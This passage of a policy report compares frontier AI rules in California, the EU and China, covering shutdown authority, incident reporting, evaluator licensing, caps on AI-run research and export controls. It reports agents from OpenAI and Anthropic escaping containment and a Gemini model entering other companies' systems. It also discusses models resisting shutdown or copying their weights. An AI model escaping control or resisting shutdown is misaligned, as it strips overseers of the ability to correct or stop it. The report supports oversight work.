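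| Emergency shutdown | No requirement | A tested plan at each company, and a state power to order a shutdown | Promises "real shutdown authority" |
| Recursive self-improvement | Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly reports on computing, and a state power to cap its use | Did not mention the cap |

The minimum standards would fix the main weakness of SB 53. Wiblin reports that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company could not, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. For that company, the law would then work much like a licensing requirement.

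Evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their findings unredacted. The state could revoke the license of an evaluator that lost its independence or expertise. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report suggests having officials assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Having officials assign evaluators would remove some of that pressure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no rule requiring this.

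The state could order an immediate shutdown only if the danger was imminent and the company was not already acting. Each company would have to test how its own shutdown plan could fail. The model might resist or copy its weights to another computer, or an outsider might get hold of the controls. A shutdown order works only on copies the company still controls, so it would not stop copies that had already been stolen or that the model had made elsewhere.

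Of the three states with frontier AI laws, California currently gives developers the longest time to report incidents. The plan would give them the shortest, 48 hours, so a developer that met California's deadline would also meet the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. But the plan's wider definition of an incident would make California's wording differ from the other two states' unless they adopted it too.

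The most unusual proposal is a limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies would report how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use to do AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin, who cares most about this part, warns that companies could relabel research as something else unless the law defines it well.

A cap on a share also permits more AI-run research as a company grows. If California caps such research at 20 percent of a developer's chips, a developer with 100,000 chips can use 20,000 for it. If the developer expands to 300,000 chips, it can use 60,000, and AI research could speed up a great deal under the same cap. A limit on the total amount of computing would avoid this, but officials would have to defend a specific number.

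### Three routes into law

The legislature returns on December 7. Wiblin describes three ways to pass the recommendations:

| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of both houses | The day the governor signs it |
| Bill passed in a special session | Majority | About three months after the session ends |

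Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, so they could pass an urgency bill without Republicans if few of their own members defected. But any member whose vote they needed could demand a weaker bill. A special session avoids that problem, but its laws would take effect somewhat later. If the session ended on February 28, that would be around the end of May.

Only the governor can call a special session. Newsom raised the idea in September, but the report came out less than seven weeks before the end of his term. During the campaign, Becerra's spokesman promised "firm guardrails" but did not answer when asked whether Becerra would adopt the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). The Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, called the kill switch "a gimmick".

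Becerra has since promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown authority. He has also said his first three jobs are "cost of living, cost of living, cost of living" (Los Angeles Times, *California's contemplative governor-elect still mulling over how to lower prices, provide healthcare*, 2026). An ordinary bill that takes effect in 2028 would be consistent with his promise to move quickly.

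The parts could also start at different times. Compulsory evaluation has to wait for licensed evaluators, and the state won't even have criteria for choosing them until May 2027. Incident reports and shutdown orders don't need evaluators, so they could begin as soon as a law took effect.

### Wiblin's argument for California

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks California may currently matter more than any other government in the world. The argument has four premises:

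1. AI systems might begin to do essentially all the work of building their successors as soon as the summer of 2027, so rules need to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most.
2. California can act before Congress does.
3. Washington is unlikely to override California's rules.
4. Frontier developers cannot leave California in time to avoid them.

If all four are true, California should go first, and it should use an urgency bill or a special session.

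Much of the plan depends on Wiblin's forecast of when the law will be needed, and Ziosi and colleagues stress "profound uncertainty" about the pace of AI development. If his date is two years too early, an ordinary bill would be in force well before it was needed, and its drafters could take most of 2027 to get it right. Some of the plan makes sense on any forecast, because OpenAI's agents have already escaped and the law did not clearly require a report.

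California seems able to act faster than Congress. A federal bill would probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and the president might still veto it. In California, the governor-elect and the legislative leaders belong to the same party. Wiblin reports that the speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a top priority and that about three-quarters of Californians wanted mandatory safety testing even before the recent incidents.

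But the executive branch can act too, and faster than Congress or any other legislature, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed. The administration has not set a public standard that applies to every developer, though, and California could probably do that first.

Only Congress could preempt California's law outright, and Wiblin hears that this has essentially no chance of happening before the new Congress begins. The midterm results make it unlikely afterward too.

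The courts are a bigger threat. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the law violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders, or lets the state shut down a model without due process. The due process claim seems the easiest to answer. Governments can generally act first in an emergency, for example by seizing spoiled food, if the owner gets a prompt hearing afterward, so the bill should provide for one.

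The claim about borders is harder, because a safety standard or a shutdown order would change the product for the whole country. If a San Francisco company rents its chips in Texas, a California cap on research would also limit what happens on computers in another state. California could reasonably answer that it is regulating decisions its residents make in San Francisco, but no court has ruled on anything quite like this.

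A company might not need to win in court if it can get a delay, as xAI did in Colorado without a ruling. If the dangerous period starts next summer, a six-month injunction would do nearly as much damage as the state losing the case. Short timelines make it harder for companies to leave California, but they also make every delay in court more harmful.

Some of the largest developers may not fight the plan. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to outside monitoring. But neither company endorsed the research cap in those statements, and it takes only one company to bring a lawsuit.

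Wiblin's claim that companies can't move all their researchers within months is plausible, but nobody seems to have published data on how long a frontier developer would need to relocate. The California Governor's Office (2026) counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state, so California could regulate much of the industry but could also lose much of it over several years.

The best evidence comes from the car industry. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, about two months after announcing the move, but in 2023 it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. An AI company could probably change its official address just as quickly. Moving its researchers would be harder, because they have homes, children in school and plenty of other employers nearby, and some would quit rather than go.

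How much the company would gain by leaving depends on the rule:

| Recommendation | Could a company avoid it by moving its headquarters and staff? |
|---|---|
| Safety standards for models sold in California | No, unless it also stopped selling there |
| Incident reports | Mostly not, if the law covers every company doing business in California |
| Emergency shutdown | Partly; California could cut off service to its own residents but would struggle to enforce a nationwide order |
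| Cap on AI-run research | Probably, because the research would then have little connection to California |

The proposal that Wiblin values most is the easiest to escape by moving out of California. It would work for a few months, while the researchers were still there, but perhaps not for a few years. That suits Wiblin's purpose of buying time for other governments to act, but it makes the proposal a poor basis for a permanent rule.

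### Money, staff and secrets

California also has to be able to run the system it creates. Wiblin acknowledges there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth and that the agencies will need money and time to hire.

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that enrolling auditors and handling complaints under a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). CAISI's whole budget is about $10 million a year, and the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million. Setting standards, licensing evaluators and deciding when to shut down a model would cost California far more than keeping a register of auditors.

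The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, so the legislature would have to fund the regulators some other way.

Even with enough money, a California official might have to decide whether a model poses an imminent danger without knowing what federal agencies have learned about it, because the federal benchmark and review framework are both secret. The federal government could give a few state officials security clearances, as it has done for counterterrorism, but the current administration has little reason to help.

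This gap matters most for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where the evidence may come from intelligence about who is trying to do harm. It matters less for loss of control, because the best evidence is inside the companies and California's evaluators would have access to it. The state therefore seems better placed to write rules on containment, monitoring and shutdown than to decide how much help with a weapon is too much.

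### The case for federal action first

The case for waiting for Washington can take the same form:

1. The worst risks are matters of national security, and the federal government has intelligence and legal powers that no state has.
2. A federal law can reach every developer in the country.
3. The voters of one state should not decide for the rest.

On this view, Congress should set the first binding standard, and the states should wait for it.

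Representative Josh Gottheimer stresses national security, Dean Ball wants one national rule for developers, and the R Street Institute objects to California deciding for other states. Ball and R Street would limit state regulation, but Gottheimer's argument does not require such limits.

The national security premise is true, but a California law would not take away any federal power. Federal agencies could still test models and control exports. A conflict would arise only if they wanted a model to stay online after California had ordered it offline, for example because the military was using it. A state law could exempt models that a company runs for the federal government.

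The strongest point in this case is that only federal law would clearly cover the Texas company that uses its model only internally. That gap in California's law is a reason for Congress to act as well, but it doesn't justify leaving the other developers without a standard in the meantime.

The complaint about voters deserves more weight now than it did under SB 53. Few people in Ohio are worse off because a company in San Francisco publishes a safety framework. But if California shut down a model that Ohio's hospitals relied on, people in Ohio would be affected and could not vote out the official responsible. Californians can reply that people in Ohio did not choose the present level of safety either, since the companies set it. That is a good defense of minimum standards, but a weaker defense of a shutdown that disrupts the whole country. California could limit the damage by letting hospitals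 and emergency services switch to an older model first, if the danger allowed it.

All of this also assumes that Congress will act. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Newsom asking for "robust, national regulations" while signing the state's auditor laws. Even the leading advocate of state action would like a federal standard. If Congress takes until 2029, waiting means each company writes its own rules for two more years.

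### The case for international action first

An argument for starting with an international agreement would run like this:

1. A dangerous model can do harm far from the country that built it.
2. If one government slows its own developers, rivals in other countries gain on them.
3. A lead for less careful developers could leave everyone in more danger than before.

Governments should therefore agree on limits together before any one of them imposes its own.

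Blomquist and colleagues supply much of the reasoning by describing rival countries in a prisoner's dilemma, but their work does not imply that every government should wait. President Trump relies on the premise about rivals but cites competition with China as a reason to speed up, and he has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

The reply depends on how much a rule slows development. Reporting an escaped agent within 48 hours takes a few people a few days. Evaluations could take weeks. If foreign rivals are eight months behind, a developer delayed one month by a rule would keep most of its lead. The cap on AI-run research, however, is meant to slow development. If it lasted long enough, rivals without a cap would catch up, so the argument for an international agreement is much stronger for the cap than for the rest of the plan.

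A first mover can also make an agreement easier to reach, as in Varian's model. If California found a way to measure AI-run research without exposing trade secrets, other governments could copy the method, though they would still need their own reasons to use it.

### Acting now and yielding later

California could set a standard now and promise to defer to a federal one once it is at least as strict. Newsom has come close to this position, saying that California's policy "should be the national baseline", according to Business Today's *Panic button*. An earlier group of experts advising the state argued in June 2025 that careful state policy could protect people and still avoid a patchwork of rules, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. Ziosi and colleagues also think the state's experience could provide evidence for federal policy.

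This approach addresses much of the case for federal action, because it does not require Congress to wait or to leave California in charge. But companies need to trust California's promise to yield, and the public needs to trust that it won't yield to something weaker.

SB 53 already allows for federal standards, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes. But its equivalence clause covers only incident reports and lets the state decide whether to accept a federal standard, so companies cannot rely on it when planning. A firmer clause would cover every duty in the new law, give the state perhaps 90 days to compare the state and federal rules, and let a company go to court if the state missed the deadline or got the comparison wrong.

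The November plan would also raise the standard that a federal rule has to meet. The 72-hour deadline in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could satisfy California's present law but not a 48-hour rule. The state could keep promising to yield while tightening its rules whenever Congress came close to meeting them. To remove the suspicion that it would do this, California could freeze the standard for two years once a federal law passes, with an exception if a serious incident exposes a gap.

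Any comparison of how well California's duties and the federal ones protect the public has to include enforcement. California's duties should stay in force until the federal duties are operating, and should return automatically if Congress repeals the federal duties or the federal office stops enforcing them.

A future California legislature could repeal the clause. Congress could make the bargain more secure by writing it into federal law, with a minimum standard for every state and a rule letting developers meet matching state duties with a single federal filing.

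### How a bad first standard could last

A standard that California writes in a hurry may be hard to change. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected that SB 813 could favor particular tests and methods before they are mature. BSA represents companies that might face audits, but its concern is sound. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI agent will escape its developer's control, and once the state licenses evaluators who use a certain test, companies will train their models and staff to pass it.

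The evaluators would then have a financial interest in keeping the existing tests. So would companies that had paid to comply, especially since SB 813 lets them use an audit as evidence in court. A careless company could use the results of an outdated test as a partial defense when sued by people it had harmed.

Other states can also copy California's mistakes, as New York and Illinois did with SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. A weak test for evaluators could spread in the same way, and then into a federal law based on California's wording.

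SB 813 offers some protection against this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The new law could go further by keeping test methods out of the statute, so that officials can change them without a vote, and by requiring evaluators to publish cases in which a model passed and later caused an incident. An expiry date would force the legislature to reconsider the law, but it could leave California with no standard if lawmakers could not agree on a replacement.

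Some parts of the plan are riskier than others. If 48 hours turns out to be too short for a useful incident report, the legislature can change the number and companies will adjust within weeks. A licensing system would be much harder to undo, and the state will have to design it before anyone knows which evaluations work.

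## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU has few if any frontier developers of its own, so it regulates those in other countries through their sales in Europe. A company outside the EU placing a general-purpose model on the European market must comply with the AI Act and appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators. EU officials can fine the company or bar its model from a market of about 450 million people, but they cannot force their way into a laboratory outside the EU.

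The EU has much less power over a company that sells nothing there. A Texas company that uses its model only for its own research would probably have no obligations to the EU, because it has placed nothing on the market. Ordering a company to withdraw an open-weight model also does little about the copies people have already downloaded.

### Duties by size of model

The act's basic duties apply to models trained with at least 10^23 operations, and its heaviest duties to those trained with at least 10^25, according to CSIS. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Open-source developers can skip some of the paperwork unless their model is subject to the heaviest duties.

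The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

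The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It considers factors including the model's capabilities and how many people and businesses use it. The US state laws have no equivalent, and CSIS thinks US lawmakers should consider one. The drawback is less predictability for developers, who can count training operations in advance but can't be sure whether the Commission will designate their model.

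### What the code of practice adds

The act describes the four duties only in general terms, so the Commission had 13 independent experts draw up a code of practice with the details. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant for models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model. It must also use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified experts. The second exception could apply often, because qualified evaluators are scarce.

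California requires companies to publish their frameworks and lets them redact sensitive parts. Under the EU code, companies give the AI Office the full documents and publish a summary only if that would help control the risk. The AI Office should therefore know more about a company's precautions than California does, but the public may learn less under the code.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to CSIS, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

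A developer has ten days to report a death in Europe but will have only 72 hours in New York, if the death counts as a critical safety incident there. But the EU rules cover many incidents that are too small to report under the US laws. The five-day deadline would apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face if the duty covers a model still in testing.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act.

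Companies must comply with the act whether or not they sign the code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. One that declines has to show this by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It also doesn't get the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). So Meta has the same four duties as OpenAI for any model above the threshold, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

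### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't settle its concerns, it can demand information, test a model itself or order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

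The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24 and may be more accurate because his firm represents model providers. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

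On November 6, after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

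The Commission had opened no formal case by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson saying only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had got into three companies' systems during a test. But the Bloomberg story mentions no plan for a case against Google.

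Any case will have to overcome the act's exemption for research and testing. The Commission maintains that the act still applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), but it is hard to say whether a test that was supposed to stay contained counts as real-world testing.

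Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the act gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. A company could reply that the article applies only to models on the market, and that the escaped models were not on the market. If the Commission loses this argument, the act will do little about a model that escapes before release.

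The office also has limited political support and a small staff of about 125 people. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, so a large fine could start a trade dispute. If the Commission is afraid to use its powers, they will do little to deter careless developers.

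The amendments to the act have changed little for frontier models, leaving the 10^25 threshold and the four duties in place. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and they became law in 2026 as the AI Omnibus. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

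One change that does affect frontier developers gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises and interview people about these systems. When one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, the AI Office therefore regulates both. Separately, the EU dropped planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to hold developers responsible.

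### One model under two sets of laws

Suppose a company whose largest model is closed and was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations sells it in Europe and the United States. That training compute is five times the EU's upper threshold but only half the 10^26 threshold used by the states.

| Duty | EU AI Act | Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | Yes | No |
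| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No |
| Publish a training-data summary | Yes | No, though California's AB 2013 requires one |
| Evaluate the model and reduce severe risks | Yes | No |
| Write a safety framework | Yes, if it signed the code; otherwise it must show compliance another way | No |
| Use outside evaluators | Usually, if it signed the code | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | No |
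| Protect the model's weights | Yes | No |

The company's revenue doesn't affect any of these answers. Further training could change the right-hand column, since the states count fine-tuning, but the company would have to use as many operations again as it already had.

The company would be a frontier developer in all three states if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if it also had enough revenue. The EU would still require it to consider more risks than the states would. CSIS notes that the US laws and bills cover weapons, serious crimes, cyberattacks and, in most cases, loss of control, while the EU code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

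American users of the smaller model may still benefit from the European duties. If the company finds a dangerous capability during its EU evaluation and retrains the model, everyone gets the safer version, but Americans won't benefit if it instead adds a filter only for European customers.

### Testing the Brussels effect

Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without anyone else's agreement. A company may follow EU rules everywhere because making separate versions costs too much, which she calls the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when the company then persuades its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors.

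Bradford's theory sets five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulated activity that can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that companies can't cheaply split into versions. Frontier AI meets the market condition. The regulator's capability is doubtful as long as the AI Office has so few people and has fined no one. Whether companies can cheaply split the product depends on the rule, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for Europe but can easily switch off a feature there.

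There is some evidence that companies apply practices in line with the EU code worldwide. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found considerable agreement between the code and several companies' published safety frameworks. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the code was finished, so the drafters probably learned at least as much from the companies as the reverse.

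A practice that appeared only after the code, and that no US law required, would be better evidence of the code's influence. Google DeepMind is one possible example. In September 2025, two months after the code listed harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, the company added that risk to its own framework, which is not limited to Europe. Google had already been studying manipulation, though, so it might have added the risk anyway.

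The training-data summaries are evidence in the other direction. If more than 30 companies had not published a proper summary a year after the duty began, the rule was not reliably changing behavior even in Europe.

Companies have also held products back from Europe. In June 2024, Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. A month later, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta was then in a dispute with European regulators over using people's posts as training data. These cases show that a company can respond to a European rule by offering less in Europe instead of changing its product everywhere, but they are limited evidence of how companies will respond to the frontier duties, which had not yet begun.

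Decisions in the United States limited the EU's access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By May 2026, the British AI Security Institute had tested the model, while EU authorities were still discussing access with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The United States imposed its export restrictions in June, and the EU had to wait months to test the model. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The EU's power to ban a model from its market is of limited use when it wants to examine one that isn't sold there.

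As for the de jure effect, CSIS thinks the American and European laws developed together rather than Brussels exporting its rules. It notes that EU negotiators used the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order as a benchmark for their own. The differences between the laws support this view. States copying Brussels would probably have adopted its lower threshold or its rules on manipulation, but they adopted neither. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which the AI Act does not.

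The Brussels effect on frontier safety therefore looks weak so far. It could strengthen if the Commission wins a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies would then have reason to change how they test models in California. A fine for letting an agent escape would be hard to avoid by changing only the European version of a product.

### Accepting each other's audits and frameworks

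A developer that sells on both continents could save work if each side accepted the other's evidence. This would be fairly easy for safety frameworks. A company can write one document that covers the EU's longer list of risks, and California's law already requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they take account of international standards. However, neither side has a rule that compliance with the other's law counts as compliance with its own.

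The EU comes closer to allowing this. A company can show compliance by means other than the code, so it could submit the framework and test results it prepared for California and ask the AI Office to accept them. The office would decide case by case, though, so the company could not be sure they would be accepted. In the US, the equivalence clauses in the three state laws cover only federal rules.

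In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. California did not put this into SB 53. Anthropic has also proposed a transparency framework, which according to CSIS was meant to work at the state, federal or international level. Rules based on a shared framework would be similar from the start, so governments would have less need to accept one another's.

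OpenAI's proposal would save companies a lot of duplicate work, but it treats signing the code as compliance. OpenAI has signed the code and may soon face a formal case over whether it met its duties. Under its proposal, California would have had to consider it compliant in the meantime. It would be safer for California to accept the documents a company prepares for the AI Office, including the full model reports, while keeping its power to investigate and sue. The company would prepare only one set of documents, and the state would learn more than it does now.

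Audits are harder to exchange because Illinois's auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, while the outside evaluators in the EU code examine the model itself. The AI Office could use an Illinois audit as evidence that a company keeps its commitments, but it would still need someone to test the model. An evaluation done for the EU would not satisfy Illinois either. The two jurisdictions could agree on one evaluator to do both jobs, with access rules and independence requirements strict enough for each.

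An agreement with the federal government would be even harder, because there is no general federal standard for the EU to accept. The AI Office can't judge whether a federal review is equivalent to its own if the framework for that review is secret and CAISI doesn't publish the results. If Congress passes the revised FRONTIER Act, the new regulator would be a more suitable partner.

Even then, an agreement might not last. The EU has twice approved arrangements for sending personal data to the United States on the grounds that American protections were adequate, and its highest court struck them down in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance. A court could also strike down an agreement on AI if it found the American rules too weak, so developers would need to keep complying with the European rules in case that happened.

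## China's rules and its open-weight models

Laws based on a company's headquarters or its sales work worst for open-weight models, because no government can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights. Many of these models come from China, and the Chinese ones accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the model-hosting site Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

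One of the strongest open-weight models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model beat every other open-weight model, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro from Beijing to Europe

K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3, a July 2026 model, that received much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot began selling access on October 23 and put the weights on Hugging Face on November 4. Its license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. However, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to it and earns over $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

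| Step | Who acts | Main rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Running a chatbot for users in China | Moonshot | Chinese registration, content and labelling rules |
| Publishing the weights | Moonshot | Chinese export registration; probably the EU AI Act |
| Selling access from American servers | A cloud company | Moonshot's license and general law, but no state frontier law |
| Building the model into a product sold in Europe | A European company | EU rules on AI systems, depending on the use |
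| Running a private copy | Anyone | Criminal law and other general laws |

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois probably don't cover Moonshot, even if it has customers in those states. No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the laws' threshold of 10^26 training operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If K3 used that much, the extra training for K3.1 Pro would have had to use four times as much computing as K3 to reach the threshold.

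K3.1 Pro may well exceed the EU's lower threshold. The AI Act treats offering a direct download as placing a model on the market, so Moonshot could have to give the EU a risk assessment and incident reports even if it has sold nothing there. If the model is below the threshold, it still might not qualify for the act's exemptions for open-source models, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that require some commercial users to get separate permission.

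Enforcing any of this would be hard. The European Commission could bar Moonshot from selling access in Europe, but a fine would be difficult to collect in Beijing. A European company that retrains Moonshot's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few will.

### Registration, content and labels

China's main rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Providers must also keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state.

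The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so publishing weights or offering a service only abroad doesn't seem to require registration under them. But a company that downloads K3.1 Pro and builds a public chatbot for China must follow the measures for that chatbot.

Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. In April 2026, the regulator took action against platforms over missing labels. The duty covers the video app CapCut's Chinese operations, according to the newsletter Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). Someone running downloaded weights in another country can leave the labels off.

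Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added the law's first mention of AI. They commit the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but give developers few specific duties. They also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The law applies to networks operated in China, so it can cover Moonshot's servers there even when the customers are foreign, but not a copy of the model in Frankfurt.

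China has addressed catastrophic risk more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers loss of control, knowledge about biological and other weapons, and the spread of flaws through open-source models. But the framework is guidance, so the state can't fine a developer just for ignoring it.

### The draft export rules

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export they ban or restrict. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a license to export the weights or core code of a model that meets any one of three tests:

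- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower size test, which also requires that the model was trained on "important data" that could endanger national security if leaked. K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test as ChinaTalk describes it.

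The commerce ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) show how the rules would treat different kinds of export:

| Export | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights openly | Automatic license, almost immediate |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | License required |
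| Selling access through an app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology for AI to generate and vary malicious code | Banned |
| Technology already public | Not covered |

Under the draft, a company would need approval to install its model for one foreign bank, but could publish the same weights worldwide almost automatically. That makes little sense as a safety rule but more as industrial policy, since China gains influence from open models. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

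In July, Chinese officials had discussed a stricter measure with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which was to limit foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Beijing could still tighten the rules by making the license for open releases harder to get, and it is the only government that can stop a Chinese model before the weights are public.

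Until the rules are final, companies must register covered exports in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and published models within a week of the announcement, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot, which released K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later, presumably had to register too. A source told Reuters that China would probably adopt the rules by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*.

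### How far open models trail closed ones

The British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two main tests they used. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network with no active defenders. It would take a human expert about 20 hours.

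| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
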